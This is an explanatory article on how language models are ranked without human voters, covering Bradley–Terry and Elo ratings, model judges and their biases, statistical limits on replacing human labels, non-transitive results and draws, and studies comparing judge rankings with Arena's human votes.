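# Ranking AI models without human voters: model judges, simulations and games

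## How models are ranked by pairwise comparison

Language models are programs that write text in reply to requests. They power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their makers release new versions every few weeks. Buyers, researchers and the makers use public rankings, or leaderboards, to compare them. Some leaderboards score models on questions with known answers. Others show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Since 2023, researchers and companies have looked for ways to rank models on open-ended work without human voters. A language model can judge the answers, a program can check what a model achieved in a simulated task, or the models can play a game against each other. Rankings based on judges and games mostly use the same statistical methods as rankings based on human votes.

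### Why pairs

A multiple-choice test needs an answer key, which exists for arithmetic and plain facts. Researchers call this ground truth, meaning an answer or result that is correct whoever marks it. There is no ground truth for a travel plan or a wedding toast. Fixed tests also become less reliable over time because their questions can end up in the training data for later models, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out.

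Chiang and colleagues ask voters to read two answers and say only which is better. They don't ask for marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not follow a common marking scheme, and one reader may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five.

A second problem with marks is that the same reader grows stricter over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes that people cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that rejected both answers as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The voters had raised their standard for both answers at once, so the results of the comparison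 stayed the same.

### How a battle works

The best-known site for such votes is Chatbot Arena. It opened in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, which, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), began as a collaboration between researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

Arena collects its data through battles, in which two anonymous models answer the same request and a visitor votes on which answer is better. The visitor can type any request, and the site draws the two models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the visitor can send follow-up requests to the same two models before voting. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on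 anonymous models count towards the ranking, which keeps a model's reputation from affecting the result.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A plain count of wins would mislead, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the opposition. It gives each competitor a single strength and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

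P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The chance depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves it unchanged, and whoever runs the ranking can pick the zero point.

Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. It stretches the numbers so that a lead of d points means

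P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead is then worth about a 64% chance of winning, a 200-point lead about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. A 60% win rate means odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which gives a win rate of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%. On the Elo scale, each 60% result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points (400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5), which puts A about 141 points above C. This estimate doesn't require A and C to have been compared directly, but it assumes that one number per model is enough to describe who beats whom.

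The gaps calculated from real votes are never this consistent. A program therefore searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, a calculation called logistic regression. The formula doesn't cover ties, so they need a convention. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, enters every vote twice and, for a tie, counts one entry as a win for each model.

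Arena originally used the Elo rule from chess, which moves points from the loser to the winner after each game, with more points moving if the result was a surprise. The rule has a setting for how far one result can move a rating, and Michigan Engineering (2025) reports that the choice of such settings can affect the ranking. Zhao and colleagues note that the order of the votes also affects the outcome. It makes sense to give more weight to a chess player's recent games, because players get better and worse over time. A fixed version of a model does not change, so all its votes can go into a single fit that ignores their order. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry strengths because they are better statistical estimates, but kept the Elo scale.

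The fit can also correct for known biases. Arena samples new and leading models more often than others, and according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the calculation reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores. Other corrections are extra terms fitted alongside the models' strengths. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since May 2026 counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles midway. In those votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did a model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each effect, and the fit estimates the effect's size and removes it from the ratings.

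Every rating has a confidence interval, so a model's rank is also uncertain. Arena shows this uncertainty as a "rank spread", which runs from the best rank the model could hold to the worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied.

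### Why anyone would replace the voters

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the second model and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. On the Elo scale, a seven-point lead means a 51% chance of winning, and a 34-point lead means about 55%. It takes nearly 10,000 battles between two models to distinguish a 51% chance from an even match with 95% confidence.

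A set of m models forms m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, and 427 models form 90,951. If Arena's votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100, barely enough to distinguish a model that wins 60% of its battles from one that is evenly matched with its opponent. The Bradley–Terry model avoids much of this problem because it also uses two models' battles with other models to compare them. Choosing pairs strategically improves the ratings only slightly. Chiang and colleagues simulated a method that picks each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. Giving every pair an equal chance required 54% more battles than this method to estimate pairwise win rates with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings, which are what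 a leaderboard shows.

Votes come in slowly, too. In early 2024 Arena collected 1,000 to 2,000 a day across all models, and it now requires at least 1,000 for a model before listing it. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model within a few hours cannot use it. Arena's voters are unpaid but get free use of the models, an arrangement that needs many voters. Fewer people can vote when the answers take expertise to read. Zhao and colleagues had 20,832 votes for 47 models, about 19 per pair. Human voters also make mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

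### An early replacement

Paid annotators are faster to organise, and their price is known. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons. They then prompted OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, to make the same choice between two answers. Thirteen of these simulated annotators, with different prompts and underlying models, stood in for a pool of people, and their 1,000 comparisons cost $12. A version for training models, with random errors added to imitate the inconsistency of real people, cost $6.

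The evaluation also avoided having to compare every pair of systems. Each system answered 805 instructions, and the annotators compared each answer with that of one fixed reference model, Davinci003. A system's score was the share of comparisons it won. Testing one more system cost $242 with human annotators and would cost about $10 at the simulated price.

On single comparisons, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and another person agreed with it 66% of the time. The simulated annotators therefore represented the group about as well as another human did. This was a modest standard, because people often disagreed with each other about these answers.

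Dubois and colleagues ran their whole procedure twice to rank the systems, once with simulated feedback and evaluation and once with people in both roles. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The simulated ranking was nearly right even though individual choices were wrong a third of the time, which can happen when the errors do not all favour the same system.

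The result is encouraging, but the systems compared were far apart in quality. The weakest won 11% of its simulated comparisons and the strongest 79%, and even a fairly crude evaluator can sort systems that far apart. The simulated annotators sometimes disagreed with the crowdworkers about more closely matched systems, which matters for a leaderboard like Arena's because the gaps at the top are all small. For example, the simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead of the best model the team had trained itself, 61% to 47%, while the crowdworkers put it slightly behind, 53% to 55%. The evaluators were not the only difference, though, because the team's model had learned from simulated feedback in the first case and human feedback in the second.

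### Three ways to decide a winner

Researchers now use "judge" for a language model that compares answers as AlpacaFarm's annotators did, and "verdict" for its decision on one pair of answers (first, second or tie). Verdicts can replace votes in the Bradley–Terry fit, and the requests can be as open-ended as before. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) has the competing models judge one another, and it ranks a new model without matching it against every model already on the list.

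A related method uses a reward model, which is trained on past human votes to score any answer. Arena has used one since 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena can use it to rank a newly released model in under an hour, and the score carries a label until enough people have voted.

An end-state check tests whether a model completed a task, without relying on a judge's opinion of its answer. For example, a model in a simulated environment might have to find a free hour in three colleagues' calendars and book a meeting. When it finishes, a program checks the calendars for the meeting. The model that reaches the goal on more tasks ranks higher, regardless of how well it described its work. This method only works for goals that someone can express as a test, which include booking a meeting but not writing a tactful email.

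When models are compared through games, two or more of them play a complete game, called an episode, and the rules determine the winner, for example by checkmate or the final count of chips. No one has to write an answer key, because the difficulty comes from the opponent. The results suit the Elo scale, which was designed for games. Models always play through a harness, the software that describes the position to the model and reads its moves, so a model can lose because the harness could not read a good move.

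### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Software makes reliability easy to achieve and easy to mistake for validity. For example, a judge that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would be perfectly reliable, but its scores wouldn't show which answers were better.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and had nine people score the same answers. (The title uses "reliability" for agreement with people, which is closer to validity.) One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers. But its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, and it scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the people does not explain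 this, since their scores correlated with each other at 0.967. The study shows that running a judge again cannot reveal an error it makes every time. It is weak evidence of how a strong judge would do with good answers, because the judge was small and the answers came from GPT-2, a tiny and very old model.

The other two methods can go wrong in the same way. A program that checks only whether a report exists will pass an empty file every time. The result of a chess game is indisputable, but someone who wants a model to draft contracts still has to ask how it relates to that work.

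## What verdicts and ratings can establish in theory

### Noise and bias

A judge's verdicts can be wrong because of noise, which is random error, or bias, which pushes them in the same direction every time. Noise is common. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's probability of preferring one item of a pair was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the pairs, so a second query could easily have produced a different verdict. Collecting four times as many verdicts halves the effect of noise on a win rate but doesn't reduce bias.

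Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of battles. The log-odds for A are the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20, which in the Bradley–Terry model is the difference between the two models' strengths. If B writes longer answers and a judge's length bias shifts its log-odds by 0.30 towards B, the judge's log-odds for A are 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, and A's win rate under that judge settles near 47.5%.

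After 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 57%, which still includes the 55% that people would give A. After 10,000 verdicts, it runs from 46.5% to 48.5%, so the extra verdicts make B look like the certain winner even though people would prefer A. This bias equals 52 Elo points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard.

A bias that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking, but differences in bias between models can distort it and are hard to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing models is more fragile than scoring a single one, because a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

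### How many human labels a judge can save

Measuring a judge's bias requires some cases where the right decision is known. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge can reduce the number of such cases needed. In their setup, every answer has a true score of 1 or 0, which might record whether it correctly answers an exam question or whether an expert preferred it to another model's answer. The judge also scores each answer 1 or 0, which costs far less than obtaining a ground-truth label. The goal is to estimate the model's average true score.

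A judge's scores can't replace the true ones, because they can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the answer key. Two models get all of those questions right and some of the others, for totals of 85% and 90%. On the questions the judge got wrong, a model loses the mark for a correct answer and gains it for an incorrect one. The 85% model therefore scores 95%, the 90% model scores 90%, and a perfect model would score 80%.

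Real cases are milder. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which that model was 79% accurate. When they re-ranked ten leading models from July 2024 with this key, the order changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

A judge that usually agrees with the ground truth can still rank models in the wrong order. If they agree on a share r of answers, the judge's average score for a model can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). On MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, judges agreed with experts about 85% of the time, which guarantees the order only for models more than 30 percentage points apart. For two models that are two points apart, agreement would have to exceed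 99%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors favour one model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators often disagreed with people and still put the systems in nearly the right order. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether an evaluator's errors will change the ranking.

A method called prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with two samples. The judge scores a large number of answers, and a small random sample also gets ground-truth labels. The estimate is

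average judge score on the large sample + average of (true score − judge score) on the small sample

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Cheap judge scores can make the first term as precise as anyone likes, but the second still depends on the small sample. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. With the best weighting of the two sources, and unlimited judge scores, one ground-truth label does the work of at most

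1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample and that the method doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the request.

The main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

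For example, say a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, and its own 100 errors are correct answers it rejects. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is then 0.44, and 1,000 labels with the judge's help are as informative as 1,800 without it. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, they are only as informative as about 1,250. An evaluator needs to find the model's few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many is a poor guide to them.

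The gains in experiments were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often far below two. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, it stayed below two for all six models. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

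The result matters most for a newly released model that is better than every existing one, because all the other available judges are weaker. For such a model, a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, for example from 10,000 to 5,000. The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Checking whether a program passes its tests is much easier than writing it, so the theorem is no obstacle there.

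The theorem also applies less readily to battles than to exams. A model's score in battles is its win rate, which is near 50% against equals. A judge's agreement with voters will often be higher than that, so the theorem's condition fails. The general limit still applies. Suppose two models are evenly matched and a judge agrees with voters 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The correlation is then 0.6, and using the judge makes each human vote worth at most 1.56 votes. At 65% agreement, the limit is 1.1, and reaching a factor of two would require about 85% agreement.

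Uncorrected judges may still rank models correctly, since their biases may be small or similar across models. The next section covers the evidence on how often their rankings match the human order. The theorem limits how far the data needed to guarantee a correct ranking can be reduced without assumptions about the judge.

### Weighting judges by their reliability

Some statisticians make such assumptions in order to get more from the same verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from the fact that some judges distinguish good answers from bad ones better than others. They give each judge k a reliability g, alongside the usual strengths a and b of the two models:

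P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(a − b)))

A judge with a high reliability g nearly always picks the stronger model, and one with g near zero picks almost at random. When every g is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A program finds the model strengths and judge reliabilities that jointly make the recorded verdicts most likely. Judges whose verdicts fit the estimated ranking get more weight, and no human votes are necessary.

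In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths less often as verdicts accumulated, because the intervals shrank around wrong values. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true strengths close to 95% of the time, as expected when the data come from the same model that is being fitted.

The gain was smaller on real data. Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten judges compare answers from 20 early chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 when they were weighted by reliability. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, matching the human ranking. But GPT-4's estimated strength was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, and each estimate was uncertain by about 0.2, so the fit did not clearly separate the two models.

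Another test combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was the ranking that the weighted model itself produced from all the data, so the result shows that the method needs fewer verdicts but provides little evidence about whether the ranking is valid.

The model assumes that judges err independently. If every judge in the example above had the same bias of 0.3 towards B, the verdicts would be the same as if B were 0.3 stronger. The program would raise its estimate of B's strength, and the judges who showed the bias most consistently could earn high reliabilities. A later section covers how often judges share errors.

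Judges can also differ in what they value. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three answers to a programming request. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A judge expert in coding prefers A to B 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each do so 15% of the time. Pooled verdicts favour A in 31% of comparisons, so B wins, and more verdicts only strengthen that result. Giving each judge a single reliability score doesn't help, because all three judges are equally sensitive to the notion of quality they share.

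Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for each judge's tastes and fit a small number of patterns to the disagreements that remain. Their method still ranks B first as the panel's consensus, but it also shows that the expert disagrees. Someone who cares about working code must decide to trust the expert, since the verdicts don't show who is right. On the Chatbot Arena data, the extra term raised accuracy in predicting unseen verdicts from 58% to 65%.

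They also added a source that always favoured a certain group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. On Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after this addition was only 0.17, compared with 0.06 with reliabilities alone and 0.03 with equal weights. On one of the four datasets, all three methods produced a partly reversed ranking. Better statistics can reduce the influence of an odd judge, but they offer little protection against a bias that affects about half the comparisons.

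### Placing a new model with old human votes

Human votes can supply what verdicts lack, and a leaderboard usually has plenty of them for older models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use these votes to place a new model that no person has yet compared with anything. Their method, ANCHOR, assumes that human votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a judge's verdicts follow

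log-odds of preferring A to B = c(a − b) + h(A's answer) − h(B's answer)

Here a and b are the strengths according to people, c is the judge's sensitivity to those strengths, and h is a bias that depends on features of each answer, such as length, formatting and content.

ANCHOR first estimates the older models' strengths from human votes. It then compares these strengths with a judge's verdicts on the same models to estimate c and h. Next, the judge compares the new model's answers with those of older models, and ANCHOR finds the strength for the new model that best explains these verdicts after allowing for the bias. A further correction accounts for errors in the earlier steps.

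The method needs no human labels for the new model. It avoids the limit of Dorner and colleagues by assuming that the judge's bias carries over from old models to new ones. The judge must treat a feature of the new model's answers as it treated that feature before, and the new answers must resemble ones it has already judged. Any bias that the recorded features don't capture, such as an unexplained preference for one company's models, remains in the new model's rating.

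Old human votes also limit the precision. Doubling every model's strength and halving every judge's sensitivity would not change the predicted verdicts, so only human votes can set the scale. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of judge comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000. The uncertainty from the judges fell sharply, but the uncertainty from the human votes hardly changed.

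The test of ANCHOR used 20 models from Chatbot Arena, with 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 judge verdicts. For each model in turn, ANCHOR estimated its rank from the verdicts, without that model's human votes. The estimates were off by 0.55 places on average, against 0.85 for the best competing method. That is accurate enough to find a model's rough position, but the typical error in strength was 0.18, or about 32 Elo points, which is too large to separate the leading models on Arena.

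The 95% intervals contained the human-based strength for only 14 of the 20 models, partly because that strength is an estimate and the intervals leave out its uncertainty. Simulations in the same paper show that a preference for length that the features don't capture can change a new model's rank while the overall correlation of the rankings stays high.

### When models beat each other in a circle

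All of these ratings give each model a single overall strength, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Statisticians call this transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors violates it.

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of battles. Every model wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, averaging 50%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three equal strengths and predicts an even match for every pair. The ratings reflect average performance accurately, but each prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

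Now someone enters an exact copy of C, which draws level with C at 50%. The average win rates become:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43.3% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 70% | 56.7% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of C | 70% | 30% | 50% | – | 50% |

B now leads and A is last, although no model has changed. B's Elo rating is about 70 points above A's, which predicts that B will win 60% of their battles, but it wins only 30%. Leaderboards often list several similar versions of one model, so if some models do beat one another in a circle, the choice of entrants can change the ranking in the same way.

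Game-playing programs can beat one another in a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, studied eight programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that adding copies of a model would not change the ratings. The method turns the table of results into a game in which two players each choose a model, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their model beats the other's. Players may choose at random, with any mix of probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.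 A model's rating is its average log-odds of beating opponents drawn from that mix.

In the circle of A, B and C, each model has a probability of one third in the equilibrium and a rating of zero. After a copy of C is added, C and its copy have a probability of one sixth each, A and B stay at one third, and every rating is still zero.

The protection against copies has drawbacks. If one model beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that model alone, and every other model's rating depends only on battles against it. The same method can rate models on a set of tasks, with one player choosing the model and the other choosing the task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may then decide the ranking even when many are available. An evaluator also can't give an important task more weight by including it twice, because the method cancels the repetition.

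Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared Nash averaging on tasks with Elo and other methods. In simulations with eight competitors and 50 tasks, the average ranking error was 0.088 for Nash averaging and 0.006 for Elo, where 0 is a perfect order and 1 a reversed one. On results from 57 Atari video games, versions that updated after every result had errors of 0.106 for Nash averaging and 0.013 for Elo. Elo was thus dependable in these tests despite its known flaws. In Nash averaging, the player who chooses tasks looks for those on which the competitors do worst, and these can be unrepresentative. The comparison is less informative about cases where models beat each other in a circle, because the simulations started from one true order, which Elo assumes exists. It also did not test Nash averaging on direct matches between models.

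Judges can also create circles, preferring A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the instructions from AlpacaEval, which compares every model with one fixed reference model. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, whatever the gap in quality. Coin tosses would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure.

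Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions removed most of the circles. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a circle in their overall win rates. But the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, so the ranking depended on which model served as the reference.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues therefore matched every model against every other and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. This raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena, a measure of how far two rankings agree, from 0.82 to 0.86. For 20 models, that means 13 of the 190 pairs were ordered differently from Chatbot Arena, instead of 17. A full set of matches requires many comparisons, so they also tried choosing a new model's opponents step by step from those near its likely position. On a list of 427 models, this takes nine opponents instead of 426, and the ranking was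 almost as good in their tests.

The evidence suggests that circles are a serious problem for single verdicts but a small one for averages over many requests. An evaluator can reduce the remaining risk by testing each model against many opponents and checking the table of pairwise results as well as the ratings.

### What a draw means

Rating methods usually treat a draw as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings together. This makes sense if a draw shows that the models are equally good. But two models of very different strength will both answer "What is the capital of France?" correctly, so we learn almost nothing about the gap between them from a draw on that request.

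Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena with about 160,000 battles, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on requests with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0, which often have a single correct answer. The gap between the models' ratings hardly affected how common draws were, except in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less common.

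The researchers then updated ratings after each battle and used them to predict the next result, including whether it would be a draw. They compared ratings that used every battle with ratings that skipped the draws. Skipping draws improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating method, and by 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. On votes about web search, for example, Bradley–Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Dropping the same number of battles at random did not help, so including the draws had made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

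The effect is small, and Tang and colleagues tested ratings that change after every battle, while Arena now fits all votes at once. The treatment of draws still affects how to read a gap between two ratings. Suppose half of all requests are so easy that A and B always draw, and A wins 70% of the rest. Counting each draw as half a win gives A a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 Elo points. Leaving the draws out gives 70% and a lead of 147 points. The 70-point lead describes how much a user would gain from A across all requests, and the 147-point lead describes how often A wins when there is no draw. If draws count as half a win, a leaderboard that collected more easy requests would report a smaller lead for A, even though neither model had changed.

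## Do judges rank models as human voters do?

### The study behind the 85% figure

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), by the team that built Chatbot Arena. The team wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, models had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

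GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in opposite orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. Otherwise, the pair counted as a tie.

On the opening questions, when GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they picked the same one 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's explanations to people who had disagreed with it. Those people found its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

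The 85% leaves out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. This small lead is easier to achieve than it sounds, and a judge can have one while making errors that most people would not make. Suppose each person sides with the majority 90% of the time. Two people then agree on 82% of questions, those where both follow the majority or both depart from it. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with each person 90% of the time, so a judge could depart from the majority on some questions and still exceed 82%.

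Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models' win rates, from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. As in AlpacaFarm, many of the pairs were easy to judge.

### Agreement on battles and agreement on rankings

Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard needs the order to be right, and as the previous section showed, a judge's agreement rate on single battles is not enough to tell whether it is. If people prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, a judge that disagrees with them at random in 30% of battles still ranks A first. A judge that disagrees in only 12% of battles, but always in favour of B, ranks B first.

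*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested judges on the rankings they produce. It had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult requests. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways: to give a mark out of 100, to choose a label from "very bad" to "very good", to say yes or no to whether the answer was good, or to compare it with an answer from an old version of GPT-4. The study measured the judges' rankings against Chatbot Arena's human ranking for hard requests in English.

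The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it ordered about 8.5% of the pairs of systems differently from the voters. GPT-4o reached 0.82, as did a reward model about a ninth of Qwen's size. Judges that were better at choosing between two answers were not always better at ranking systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same mismatch.

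How the researchers prompted a judge mattered nearly as much as which model they used. Every language model except GPT-4o produced better rankings when it gave answers marks or labels than when it compared them. The usual advice is to ask human voters for comparisons, but a single judge at least applies the same marking scheme to every answer.

Some judges also exaggerated the gaps between systems. Where people preferred one system in 80% of battles, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues call such judges decisive. Judges may be decisive because they rely on superficial signs of a strong model, or because human votes combine many people's tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%. Decisiveness widens the gaps between systems without changing their order, and more decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55).

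Biases for or against particular systems changed the order. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking and had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges with larger biases of this kind tended to agree less with the human ranking (a correlation of −0.56). Averaging the judges' rankings would not have removed these two errors, because many judges shared them.

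### A preregistered test on the voters' own battles

The judges in JuStRank read only similar requests, not the conversations people had voted on. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave judges the voters' actual battles. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, sample, prompt and analysis code before collecting the verdicts.

They used 4,000 battles between nine systems, taken from votes Arena collected from April to July 2025. The battles covered 33 of the 36 possible pairs, with about 120 battles each. Every battle had a single request and a human vote for one of the two answers, with no ties. The five judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. As in MT-Bench, each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and an answer had to win both times.

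Han and Kim changed their plan in two ways after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), because they did not open another hosting account. They also changed the rule for combining the judges' verdicts into a majority verdict. The hypothesis tests did not use the majority rule, but including the sixth judge could have changed the medians.

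The main hypothesis was the optimistic reading of earlier work, that judges disagree with people on many battles and still rank systems much as people do. Han and Kim measured agreement on battles with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The researchers predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, within the predicted range, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed.

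| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs ordered differently from voters (of 36) | Significant results that matched voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

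The last column covers the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. It shows how many of those pairs also had a significant winner according to the judge, and how often the judge and the human voters agreed.

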